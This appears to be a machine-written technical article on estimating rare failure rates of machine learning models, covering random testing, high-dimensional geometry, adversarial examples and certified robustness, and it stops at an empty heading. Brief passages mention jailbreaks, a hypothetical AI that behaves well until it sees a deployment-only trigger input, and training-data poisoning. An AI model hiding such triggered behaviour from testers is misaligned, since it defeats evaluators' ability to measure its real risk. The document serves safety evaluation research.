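# Estimating rare failure probabilities of machine learning systems in high dimensions

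## Failure sets, failure rates and the limits of random testing

Estimating a rare failure probability means estimating how often a system will fail when its failures are too rare for ordinary testing to find. Structural engineers face this problem with buildings that almost never collapse. It arises in machine learning because a trained model can behave well on nearly every input and badly on a tiny fraction of them. An input is usually a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which makes it a point in a space with that many dimensions. Concentration of measure theorems limit how far a typical point in such a space can lie from a region of given probability. It is less clear how much these theorems help in estimating the probability of a failure.

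### Defining the failure rate

Let M be a model, and let C be a test that returns 1 when an output of M counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. Let μ be the input distribution, from which test inputs are drawn. The failure set E is the set of inputs x for which C(M(x)) = 1. The failure rate μ(E) is the probability that a random draw from μ lands in E. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) call the task of estimating this rate when it is too small for random sampling "low probability estimation".

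The estimated failure rate depends heavily on C's accuracy. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, uses an AI engineering assistant as its running example, and C flags any suggestion that would lead to large-scale harm. The Center, which works on AI alignment theory, concedes that nobody yet knows how to build a reliable enough detector. C must be more accurate when failures are rarer. If the true failure rate is one in a million and C wrongly flags one harmless output in 100,000, false alarms will outnumber real failures by about ten to one.

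Structural engineers often define failure with a function that also measures how close a surviving structure came to failing, which a pass-or-fail test does not. In *Accelerated Weight Histogram Method for Rare Event Simulations* (2022), a structure fails when this "limit state function", G(x), is zero or below.

A failure can be rare because the input is unusual or because the output is. In the first case, the model fails on the input every time, but hardly anyone sends it. The second case arises because language models commonly choose each word partly at random, so one question can have many possible answers, a few of them harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that safety evaluations have concentrated on varying the inputs and have sampled only one or a few outputs for each. They put 313 harmful requests to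 Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it took its most probable word at each step. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces a given behavior. Averaging this probability over the input distribution gives the overall failure rate, which doesn't show how failures are spread across queries. A rate of one in a million could mean that one query in a million always fails, or that every query fails one time in a million. Repeating a single ordinary query a billion times would produce about a thousand failures in the second case and almost certainly none in the first.

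The definition of μ(E) covers both cases if the input includes the random numbers that the model uses to pick its words. E is then a set of pairs, each made up of a query and a sequence of random numbers, and μ is a distribution over such pairs.

### The cost of direct sampling

The obvious way to estimate μ(E) is to draw N inputs at random and report the share that fail. This is direct sampling, also known as Monte Carlo. Write p for the true failure rate. Each draw scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so a single score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Averaging N independent scores divides the variance by N, which gives the estimate a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). The relative error is this standard deviation divided by p:

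relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) when p is small.

The accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which at p = 10⁻⁶ takes about 10⁸ draws. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives the general result that a relative error of δ needs N = 1/(pδ²) draws.

Absolute error is a poor measure of accuracy when the failure probability p is very small. If p = 10⁻⁶, a method that always returns zero has an absolute error of only 10⁻⁶, yet it is useless. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) makes this argument for measuring error relative to p, which gives an estimate of zero an error of 100%.

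Direct sampling nonetheless usually gives an estimate of zero when N is well below 1/p. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) includes 30 independent simulations of a structural example with a failure probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. At 4,000 draws per simulation, 29 of the 30 produced no failures. The other produced one, for an estimate of 1/4,000, which is roughly seventeen times too high. Direct sampling is correct on average, but here the average consists of many zeros and an occasional large overestimate. Wu and Hilton point out that a sample like this cannot even distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

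These formulas do not depend on the number of dimensions. Random testing works as well in ten thousand dimensions as in one, and it needs many samples only because failures are rare.

### What a clean test record shows

If N random draws produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N. This is called the rule of three. If the rate is p, the chance that all N draws pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with more than 95% probability. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for N above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and credited the formula to the statistician Hanley.

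| Failure rate | Draws to estimate it with 10% relative error | Failure-free draws to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁵ | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 3 billion |

The bound takes about a thirtieth as many draws as the estimate, but a system is likely to meet it only if its true failure rate is well below the bound. A system with a true rate of exactly 10⁻⁶ has only a 5% chance of getting through three million draws without a failure. At a rate of 10⁻⁷, the chance is about 74%.

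The bound is also easy to misuse as an estimate. Suppose one system has passed a thousand tests and another a million, with no failures in either. Their upper bounds differ by a factor of a thousand, but the tests give no evidence that the systems differ. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later predictions or decisions. It recommends a Bayesian approach, which expresses what was known before the test as a probability distribution over p, updates it on the result, and uses the whole updated distribution in later calculations. The answer then depends heavily on the starting distribution, because zero failures do little to correct a bad one.

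### Why such small rates matter

A failure rate of one in a million would hardly be worth estimating for a system that ran a thousand times, but some systems run far more often. Jones and colleagues contrast evaluation sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with deployed language models that process billions of queries a day. Angell and colleagues calculate that a million queries a day at a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ yield one harmful output a day on average. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each of them sent one message a day, the same rate would mean a thousand failures a day.

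E stays the same as long as the model does, but its probability can also change with the inputs people send. Wu and Hilton cite jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, as a case where an adversary chooses the new inputs. In a milder shift, where no input becomes more than K times as probable as before, the failure rate rises by at most a factor of K. If K is 1,000, a rate of 10⁻⁶ could rise to 10⁻³, while a rate of 10⁻¹² could rise only to 10⁻⁹, which is still negligible. This gives developers a reason to care about rates far below one failure per lifetime of the system.

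The guarantee offers little protection against someone who has found a failing input and sends it every time. The Alignment Research Center raises a harder possibility, an AI system that behaves well until it receives a particular input that it predicts it will see in use and that its testers cannot construct. Testers would then learn very little about the system's behavior in practice from its failure rate on their own distribution.

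Finally, some failures are so severe that even one is unacceptable. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance of even one such failure in a billion uses. The failure rate must then be no higher than about 10⁻¹¹. By the rule of three, showing this with random tests would take 3 × 10¹¹ draws without a failure, which is 300 times the number of uses in the deployment.

### Lengths and angles in high-dimensional space

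A pass-or-fail test does not record how close each input came to failing. Measuring the distance from ordinary inputs to the nearest failure might therefore reveal something about E that random draws do not. Distances in high-dimensional space are counterintuitive, so we first need a few facts about random points.

A grayscale image 28 pixels wide and 28 pixels high is a list of 784 brightness values, or one point in 784-dimensional space. Such a space has an enormous amount of room. Vershynin illustrates this with two cubes in *High-Dimensional Probability*, a standard textbook. Doubling the side of a cube in n dimensions multiplies its volume by 2ⁿ, which is 4 in the plane and about 10²³⁶ in 784 dimensions.

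The simplest random point in n dimensions is a draw from the standard Gaussian distribution. Each of its n coordinates is an independent draw from the ordinary bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The distribution is isotropic, meaning that it varies equally in every direction. (Real images do not, and a random Gaussian point would look like static.)

The squared length of the point is the sum of its n squared coordinates. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so the squared length averages n and the length is close to √n. The squared length has a standard deviation of √(2n), and taking the square root reduces this to about √(2n)/(2√n) ≈ 0.7 for the length, whatever the value of n. In 784 dimensions, nearly every draw lies between 26 and 30 units from the center. Vershynin describes the result as a thin shell around a sphere of radius √n. Draws almost never land near the center, even though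 the Gaussian density is highest there, because that region contains so little of the volume.

Each coordinate of a draw still follows an ordinary bell curve. Its typical size is about 1, and it falls between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time, in 784 dimensions as in one. The same is true of the component along any direction chosen in advance, because the standard Gaussian looks the same after any rotation. A typical point is therefore 28 units from the center but only about 1 unit from it along any such direction, because its length comes from many small components added together.

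Two random directions are therefore almost perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that one of them points along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the other draw divided by its length, roughly 1/√n. For n = 784 that is about 0.036, so the angle is typically within a couple of degrees of 90. By the same reasoning, two independent draws lie about √(2n) apart, or nearly 40 units here, and very few pairs are much closer or farther apart.

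### Distance to a failure

The distance from an input x to the failure set E is the distance from x to the nearest point of E. If E has no nearest point because it does not include its own boundary, the distance is the lower limit of the distances from x to the points of E. Distance means straight-line distance unless stated otherwise. Some research on classifiers instead uses the largest change to any single coordinate, which can differ greatly from straight-line distance. For an input with 784 coordinates, changing every coordinate by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 on that measure and a straight-line distance of 2.8.

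The ε-expansion of E, written E_ε, is E together with every point within distance ε of it. Its probability μ(E_ε) is the chance that a random input fails or lies within ε of an input that does. This chance equals the failure rate when ε is 0 and never decreases as ε increases. The value of ε at which it reaches one half is the median distance from a random input to the nearest failure.

A small expansion can greatly increase a set's volume in high dimensions. If E is a ball in the plane and ε is 1% of its radius, the expansion adds about 2% to its area. In 784 dimensions, the same relative expansion multiplies the ball's volume by 1.01⁷⁸⁴, or about 2,400. A failure set can have another shape, and its probability may not grow in proportion to its volume. For certain distributions, isoperimetric inequalities give the smallest possible value of μ(E_ε) for a given μ(E), whatever the shape of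 E.

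## Theorems on how far typical inputs can lie from a failure

A disc has the shortest boundary of any shape in the plane with a given area. This is the oldest isoperimetric inequality, which Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain as the problem of enclosing a given area with as little fence as possible. A disc also gains the least area when it expands. Adding every point within ε of a set of area A gives a total area of at least A + 2ε√(πA) + πε², with equality for a disc. A long strip or a set of small, scattered pieces has more edge for its area, so it gains more.

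For failure sets, probability takes the place of area, and the shape that expands least depends on the input distribution. Mathematicians have identified that shape for the uniform distribution on a sphere and for the isotropic Gaussian.

### Caps and half-spaces

According to Paul Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, spherical caps have the smallest ε-expansion, for every ε, of all subsets of the sphere with the same probability under the uniform distribution. Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, states this for caps of every size, which matters here because failure sets are usually far smaller than a hemisphere. The result holds for both straight-line distance and geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path along the surface. Geodesic distance is longer, by a factor of at most π/2.

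One standard proof turns any set into a cap by repeated reflection. It fixes a point on the sphere as the pole and cuts the sphere in half with a plane through its center. It then moves each point of the set that lies in the half without the pole to its mirror image, unless that image is already in the set. These moves leave the set's probability unchanged and cannot enlarge its expansion. Repeating them with other planes pushes the set toward the pole, and in the limit the set becomes a cap.

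Half-spaces are the sets that expand least under an isotropic Gaussian distribution. Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson proved this in 1974, as did Christer Borell independently a year later. Their proofs relied on Lévy's inequality and a link between spheres and Gaussians. *High-Dimensional Measures and Geometry* (Kavruk, 2010) gives the simplest case of this link, in which the distribution of one coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius √n approaches a standard Gaussian as n grows. The same is true of any fixed number of coordinates, so a Gaussian distribution is approximately the projection of a uniform distribution on a sphere of far higher dimension. A half-space corresponds to a cap on that sphere. Since projection never increases distances, Lévy's inequality carries over to Gaussians, with half-spaces in place of caps.

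To state the result exactly, let N(0, σ²I) be the standard Gaussian distribution rescaled so that each coordinate has standard deviation σ. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a single standard Gaussian draw falls below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. For every failure set E and every ε,

μ(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) + ε/σ).

This inequality becomes an equality for a half-space. If the half-space's edge lies a distance a from the center, its probability is Φ(−a/σ). Expanding it by ε gives another half-space, with its edge at a − ε.

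Among sets of equal probability, half-spaces gain the least probability when expanded because they have the smallest boundary, weighted by Gaussian density. Expanding a set by a tiny distance ε adds roughly ε times the Gaussian density integrated over its boundary. An expanded half-space is still a half-space, so its weighted boundary remains the smallest for its probability as it grows.

Failure sets of other shapes lie closer to typical inputs than a half-space with the same failure rate. Take σ = 1, 784 dimensions and a failure rate of 1%. If E is a half-space, its edge is 2.33 from the center, which is also the median distance from a random input to E. If E consists of two opposite half-spaces with 0.5% each, their edges are 2.58 from the center. A random input is usually off-center, and so closer to one of them, which makes the median distance to E only 1.90. If E is a ball around the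 center, it needs a radius of about 26.4 to hold 1% of the probability. Most inputs lie in a thin shell just outside the ball, at a median distance of about 1.6.

### The median distance to a failure

Since Φ⁻¹(½) = 0, the right-hand side of the Gaussian inequality reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), writing μ for the failure rate μ(E). The left-hand side, μ(E_ε), must have reached one half by then, so the median distance can be no larger. This gives the form that Ford and colleagues use:

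median distance to E ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ), for any failure rate below one half.

Setting the right-hand side to 0.99 instead gives a distance within which at least 99% of inputs have a failure. This distance is always 2.33σ more than the limit on the median.

| Failure rate | Upper limit on the median distance | Upper limit for 99% of inputs | Median limit as a share of an input's typical length, in 784 dimensions |
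|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33σ | 4.65σ | 8% |
| 10⁻³ | 3.09σ | 5.42σ | 11% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75σ | 7.08σ | 17% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.00σ | 8.32σ | 21% |

Reducing the failure rate μ from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ only about doubles the limit, because the probability beyond t standard deviations shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/2). The limit therefore grows only as √(log(1/μ)). Even at a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ it is about 21σ, less than the 28σ between a typical input and the center in 784 dimensions.

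The limit does not depend on the number of dimensions, n, but a typical input's distance from the center grows as √n. A failure 4.75σ away is nearly five times as far as that distance in one dimension, but only a sixth as far in 784 dimensions. Ford and colleagues give an example in which a classifier's failure set is assumed to be a half-space, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of an image wrong. The copies are made by adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, so the nearest failure is 0.23 from the original image. In three dimensions, a typical copy is about 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest failure. In the 3,072 dimensions of the small color images in the CIFAR-10 dataset, a typical copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest failure.

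If the failures form a half-space, the distance from the original image to the nearest failure equals the median distance for its noisy copies. For other shapes, the original image can be much farther from a failure, because the theorem covers only typical draws from the distribution, and the original image, which is at the center, is not typical. Suppose that σ = 1 and that a model fails on every point more than 29.6 from the center of a 784-dimensional Gaussian, so that about 1% of draws are failures. The median draw is only about 1.7 from a failure, while the center is 29.6 from one.

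### The same calculation on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied Lévy's inequality to a classification problem. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model fail. Image classifiers that make very few errors in ordinary testing have adversarial examples close to almost every image, and Gilmer and colleagues asked whether geometry alone could produce this pattern. In their problem, inputs lie on one of two concentric spheres and the model must tell which. They proved that if a model misclassifies a share μ of the points on the inner sphere, which has radius 1, and μ is at most one half, then the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. Neural networks they trained on the problem had distances close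 to this limit.

The formula follows from the distribution of a single coordinate. A random point on the unit sphere is a standard Gaussian point divided by its length, which is close to √n. Each coordinate of the point on the sphere is therefore roughly a draw from N(0, 1/n). Klartag bounds the resulting error in probability by a constant divided by n.

Lévy's inequality implies that, among failure sets of rate μ, a cap lies farthest from typical points. We can rotate the sphere so that this cap consists of the points whose first coordinate is greater than some height b. Its probability is about 1 − Φ(b√n), and setting this equal to μ gives b = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. The first coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a point at the median distance from the cap lies on the equator, where that coordinate is 0. The geodesic distance from the equator to the cap is arcsin b, which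 is almost exactly b when b is small. The median distance to any failure set of rate μ is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

Gilmer and colleagues used the average distance where this calculation uses the median, but the two hardly differ. For a cap of 1% in high dimensions, the average is about 0.15% larger. The proof sketch in their appendix includes an unneeded factor of √2 and gives the height of the cap the wrong sign. The curve they plotted for comparison with their networks has neither error.

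A cap is the most compact set of its area on a sphere, so it is surprising that its edge lies near the equator in high dimensions. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1% of the surface is a small disc around the pole, with its edge 78.5 degrees from the equator. In higher dimensions, the edge of a cap with the same fraction of the surface is closer to the equator. The angles below come from the exact formula for the area of a cap.

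| Dimensions | Angle from the equator to a cap with 1% of the surface | Angle from the equator to a cap with one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.5° | 89.9° |
| 100 | 13.4° | 26.9° |
| 784 | 4.8° | 9.7° |
| 10,000 | 1.3° | 2.7° |

The cap has to reach this far because almost none of the sphere's surface is near the pole. The points at an angle θ from the pole form a smaller sphere of radius sin θ, whose area is proportional to (sin θ)ⁿ⁻². On a globe, this smaller sphere is a circle of latitude, and its length shrinks gradually toward the pole. In 784 dimensions the exponent is 782, so at 80 degrees from the pole the area is only about six millionths of its value at the equator. Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, show that a cap extending an angle r from the pole, where r is at most 90 degrees, has no more than ½(sin r)ⁿ⁻¹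 of the surface. In 784 dimensions, a cap that extends halfway from the pole to the equator therefore has less than 10⁻¹¹⁸ of the surface, and a cap must reach almost to the equator to hold even a millionth.

Klartag points out that nearly all of the sphere's surface lies within a distance of order 1/√n of any equator. So wherever a failure set has its pole, most points lie only slightly beyond its edge.

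### Concentrated spaces in general

Exact isoperimetric inequalities exist for only a few distributions, but a weaker property, concentration, is enough to limit the distance to a failure. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) defines this property using the concentration function α(b), the largest probability that can remain outside the b-expansion of a set with probability at least one half. The b-expansion contains every point within distance b of the set. A space is concentrated if α(b) falls quickly as b grows. The definition works for any measure of distance under which the expansions have well-defined probabilities.

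Their theorem has two steps:

- If μ(E) > α(b₁), then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of E.
- If, in addition, α(b₂) ≤ γ, then at least 1 − γ of all inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of E.

To prove the first step by contradiction, suppose that E_b₁ has probability at most one half. Then the set S of all inputs outside E_b₁ has probability at least one half. By the definition of α, the b₁-expansion of S has probability at least 1 − α(b₁), which is more than 1 − μ(E). The expansion must therefore overlap E, so some point of S lies within b₁ of a point of E. That point of S belongs to E_b₁, which contradicts the definition of S. The second step follows because E_b₁ has probability above one half, so expanding it by a further b₂ leaves out a probability of at most α(b₂).

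In many spaces α(b) is at most k₁e^(−k₂nb²), where k₁ and k₂ do not depend on the dimension n. A collection of such spaces is called a normal Lévy family. Solving for b shows that, for any distance greater than √(ln(k₁/μ)/(k₂n)), more than half of inputs lie within that distance of a failure. Increasing the distance by a further √(ln(k₁/γ)/(k₂n)) includes all but a share γ of inputs. Mahloujifar and colleagues list the sphere, the Gaussian, the unit cube and the solid ball as examples, with distances scaled so that the space has a width or typical length of about 1. Less familiar examples include the set of all rotations and the set of all orderings of n objects.

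The general theorem gives a looser limit than the exact calculation with caps. For the sphere in three or more dimensions, Aubrun and colleagues prove that α(b) is at most ½e^(−nb²/2) in geodesic distance. In 784 dimensions with a failure rate of 1%, the first step then limits the median distance to at most 0.100, while the exact calculation gives 0.083.

What the theorem gains is breadth. One of its most useful cases is a product space, where each input is a list of n independent parts, which need not be numbers or have the same distribution. The distance between two inputs is the number of parts in which they differ, known as the Hamming distance. For any failure set E in such a space, Mahloujifar and colleagues show that

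average Hamming distance to E ≤ √(n ln(1/μ)/2).

Let f(x) be the Hamming distance from x to E, and let a be its average. Changing one part of x changes f by at most 1, so by McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that f falls to 0, which is a below its average, is at most e^(−2a²/n). Since f is 0 exactly on E, μ ≤ e^(−2a²/n), and solving for a gives the limit. If the failure set were far from most inputs, f would have to fall far below its average to reach 0, which rarely happens when f depends on many independent parts and each can change it by at most 1.

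For 10,000 fair coin flips and a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, the limit is 263 flips, or 2.6% of the sequence. If failure means at least 5,238 heads, which has a probability of about one in a million, a typical sequence with 5,000 heads is 238 flips away. The limit is therefore nearly as tight as possible in this case.

The examples in a training set are often independent, unlike the parts of an image or a sentence, which rarely are. Mahloujifar and colleagues use this independence to study an attacker who tampers with training data. Here each "input" is an entire training set, and E is the set of training sets that lead a fixed, non-random learning algorithm to produce a bad model. Suppose that one training set in a million is in E, and that each contains a million examples. An attacker who can see the whole training set then needs to replace, on average, at most about 2,630 examples to produce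 a bad model, and every replacement can carry a correct label.

### Changes of label on the hypercube

All the limits so far need a failure rate above zero, because if a model never fails, E is empty and there is no distance to measure. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) instead measure the distance to a change of label, and prove a result that applies even to a perfect classifier.

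Their inputs are images whose n pixel values each lie between 0 and 1, so every image is a point in an n-dimensional hypercube of volume 1. Each class of image has its own probability density over the cube. Let U be the highest value that the density of one class reaches. If images of the class filled the cube evenly, U would be 1, and it rises as the class occupies less of the cube. Suppose that the classifier assigns this class to at most half of the cube's volume. Then, with probability at least

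1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε),

a random image of the class is either misclassified already or lies within ε of a point that the classifier labels differently. The printed theorem has −2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, identify this as a typo and take the correct exponent from the proof.

The proof maps Gaussian space to the cube by applying Φ to each coordinate, which turns a standard Gaussian point into a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the mapping shrinks all distances by a factor of at least 2.5. Expanding a set by ε in the cube therefore covers at least as much volume as the Gaussian probability covered by expanding the corresponding set by 2.5ε. The points that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half of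 the cube. By the Gaussian inequality, the points more than ε away from them have volume at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε), which is less than e^(−πε²)/(2πε). The probability that an input from the class lies in this region is at most U times the region's volume.

Suppose two classes each fill one half of the cube evenly, so that U = 2, and a classifier labels every point correctly. With ε = 1, the formula gives a probability of 98.6%, so almost every image is within a distance of 1 of the other class, whatever the shape of the boundary between the classes. For comparison, two random points of the cube in 784 dimensions are typically about 11.4 apart.

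Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for the number of pixels that an attacker must change. With probability at least 1 − 2Ue^(−k²/n), an image is either already misclassified or can be made so by changing at most k pixels. In the same example, changing 69 of the 784 pixels is enough for 99% of images.

The result is much weaker when distance means the largest change to any single pixel. The limit is then the same number as for straight-line distance, and a limit of 1 is useless because no pixel can change by more than 1. Shafahi and colleagues note that little improvement is possible on the cube. For example, if the label depends only on whether the first pixel is above one half, an attacker must change that pixel by 0.25 on average. That change is small compared with the straight-line distance between images, but large for a single pixel.

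A change of label counts as a failure only if the altered image should have kept its old label, which Shafahi and colleagues assume for changes too small to notice. In the example of the perfect classifier, a point with a different label belongs to the other class, so reaching it is not a failure. The formula of Shafahi and colleagues contains U but no failure rate, so it bounds the distance to the classifier's decision boundary whether the model fails often or never. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues add that the bound becomes uninformative if U grows fast enough with the number of dimensions.

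### What the theorems prove

Each theorem about failure sets gives an upper limit on the distance from most inputs to the nearest failure. For a given distribution that satisfies the theorem's assumptions and a given failure rate above zero, the same limit holds for every failure set with that rate, whatever model produced it. The limit depends on the distribution. Gilmer and colleagues expected that a similar limit might hold for a Gaussian with unequal variances, provided that inputs vary widely in enough directions.

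The theorems set no lower limit on the distance from a typical input to a failure, because a failure set can have a tiny probability and still come close to every input. Under a standard Gaussian distribution, let the failure set E be a stack of parallel slabs, each 10⁻⁷ thick and spaced 0.1 apart. The failure rate is about one in a million, yet no point in the space is more than 0.05 from a failure. If E is instead a half-space with the same failure rate, the median distance from an input to a failure is 4.75. All typical distances between these two cases are also possible, so the failure rate alone does not determine the distance for a given model.

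The theorems also don't determine the shape of the failure set. The set must be a half-space or a cap only if its distance from typical inputs equals the theorems' upper limit. At any smaller distance many shapes are possible, including a ball, a pair of half-spaces or a large number of scattered fragments.

The theorems also provide no method for finding a failure. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding a neural network's nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Knowing the distance does not help much without the direction. Suppose E is a half-space 4.75σ from a typical input in 784 dimensions. A step of 4.75σ straight toward E reaches it, but a step of the same length in a random direction typically changes the distance by only about 0.17σ, and is as likely to increase it as to reduce it.

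## What the geometry implies for estimating a failure rate

The Gaussian theorem limits the distance to a failure when the failure rate is known. Testers usually want to do the reverse and infer the rate from distances. The theorem lets them conclude that failures are rare if failures are proven to be far from typical inputs, but not that failures are common if they are close.

### From a certified distance to a failure rate

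Let r be the median distance from a random input to the nearest failure. For an isotropic Gaussian in which each coordinate has standard deviation σ, and a failure rate μ below one half, the theorem states that r ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Solving for μ gives

μ ≤ Φ(−r/σ).

If the median distance from an input to the nearest failure is 4.75σ, for example, the failure rate is at most about one in a million. More generally, if a share q of inputs lies within r of a failure, the failure rate is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ).

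A tester needs very few inputs to use this limit. Suppose she draws five at random and proves that each is at least 4.75σ from every failure. If the median distance were below 4.75σ, each input would have at least an even chance of being closer than that, so the probability of all five passing would be at most 1/32. She can therefore conclude with about 97% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁶. Random testing would need about 3.5 million draws without a failure to support the same conclusion. If 300 inputs all pass the distance check, the rule of three limits the share of inputs closer than 4.75σ to 1%, which lowers the limit on the failure rate to about 7 × 10⁻¹³.

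The proofs provide nearly all the evidence here, because a random test checks one point, while each proof covers every point in a ball around an input. The radius of such a ball is a certified distance, a proven lower bound on the distance from the input to the nearest failure. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reviews the methods for computing certified distances. Exact methods determine whether any change smaller than a given size alters a network's label, but at the time nobody had made them work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (internal values). Conservative methods work on larger networks, but they sometimes fail to certify a safe input.

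The limit can also be far above the true rate, because the two are equal only when the failure set is a half-space. The stack of thin slabs described earlier has a failure rate of about one in a million, but its median distance is 0.025σ, so the formula gives a limit of 49%.

### What a search for failures can show

Most published distances for neural networks come from searches. Ford and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which changes the input in small steps that make an error more likely and moves it back whenever it goes beyond a set radius. Any failure the search finds gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failure, but the formula above needs a lower bound.

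A search for one particular wrong label can find a failure much farther away than the nearest one. Starting from a photograph of a panda, Ford and colleagues searched for an altered image that their classifier would label a miniature poodle, and found one at a distance of 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found a failure at 0.024, about an eighth as far away. There may be closer failures that neither search found.

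If a tester uses distances from a search in the formula, she can badly underestimate the failure rate. Suppose the true median distance is 3.09σ, but her search typically stops at failures 4.75σ away. She would put the upper limit at 10⁻⁶, while the true rate could be as high as 10⁻³. A search that finds nothing is no better evidence of a low rate, since it may have missed the failures. Even if a search finds a failure close to every input, failures may still be rare, as the slabs illustrate.

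A failure can be close to an input and still hard to reach by random steps, because a random step of length ε in n dimensions moves only about ε/√n along any fixed direction. If the failures form a half-space at distance r from the starting point, the step reaches them with probability about Φ(−r√n/ε), provided ε is much larger than r. In Ford and colleagues' example with 3,072 dimensions, random steps of length 5.54 reach a failure 0.23 away only 1% of the time. A random step of length 0.46, twice the distance to the failure, has less than one chance in 10¹⁹² of reaching one.

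### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses the same geometry to get from random samples to a certified distance. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which gives an input x the label that f gives most often to copies of x with added Gaussian noise N(0, σ²I). Cohen and colleagues proved that if f gives one label to a share p > 1/2 of the noisy copies, then g gives that label to every point within a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) of x. If 99% of the copies get the same label, the certified distance is 2.33σ.

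Let E be the set of points to which f does not give the original label. The noise around x lands in E with probability 1 − p. Suppose the center of the noise moves by a distance δ. A half-space facing the direction of the move gains more probability than any other set with the same starting probability, because it contains the points whose density grows by the largest factor. Its probability rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) + δ/σ), which reaches one half when δ = σΦ⁻¹(p). For any smaller δ, the original label keeps its majority, whatever the shape of E. Cohen and colleagues showed that no larger distance can be proved from p alone.

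With μ = 1 − p, this distance equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is also the isoperimetric theorem's upper limit on the median distance to a failure of f. In the certificate, it is a lower limit on the distance from x to the nearest failure of g. Failures of f can lie right next to x without changing g's output, as long as they are outvoted.

For a neural network, p has to be estimated from samples. At best, all N noisy copies get the same label, which shows with confidence 1 − α that p is at least α^(1/N). Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, which limits the certified distance to about 3.8σ. They round this to 4σ, but certifying 4σ would take about 218,000 copies, 5σ about 24 million, and 6σ about 7 billion. These sample sizes follow from the rule of three, with 6.9 in place of 3 because the confidence level is 99.9% rather than 95%.

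In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the best smoothed classifier for a distance of 0.5 was certifiably correct on 49% of test images, and the best one for a distance of 3.0 was certifiably correct on 12%. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute. Wider noise allows certification at longer distances but makes images harder to recognize, and ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

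Smoothing can in principle prove very low failure rates if its noise is wider than the variation in the inputs. Suppose that the inputs are noisy copies of an image with standard deviation σ, and that g uses noise of 2σ. If f correctly labels all 100,000 smoothing copies of each of five random inputs, each input has a certified distance of 7.6σ. By the formula for μ, the failure rate of g is then at most about 10⁻¹⁴, with 96% confidence. Testing a classifier directly on the same number of draws, half a million, would give a limit of about 7 × 10⁻⁶. However, the smoothing result requires f to be almost perfect on much noisier images than those it will be used on. It also assumes an exact majority vote, which a working system can only approximate by sampling.

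### Importance sampling

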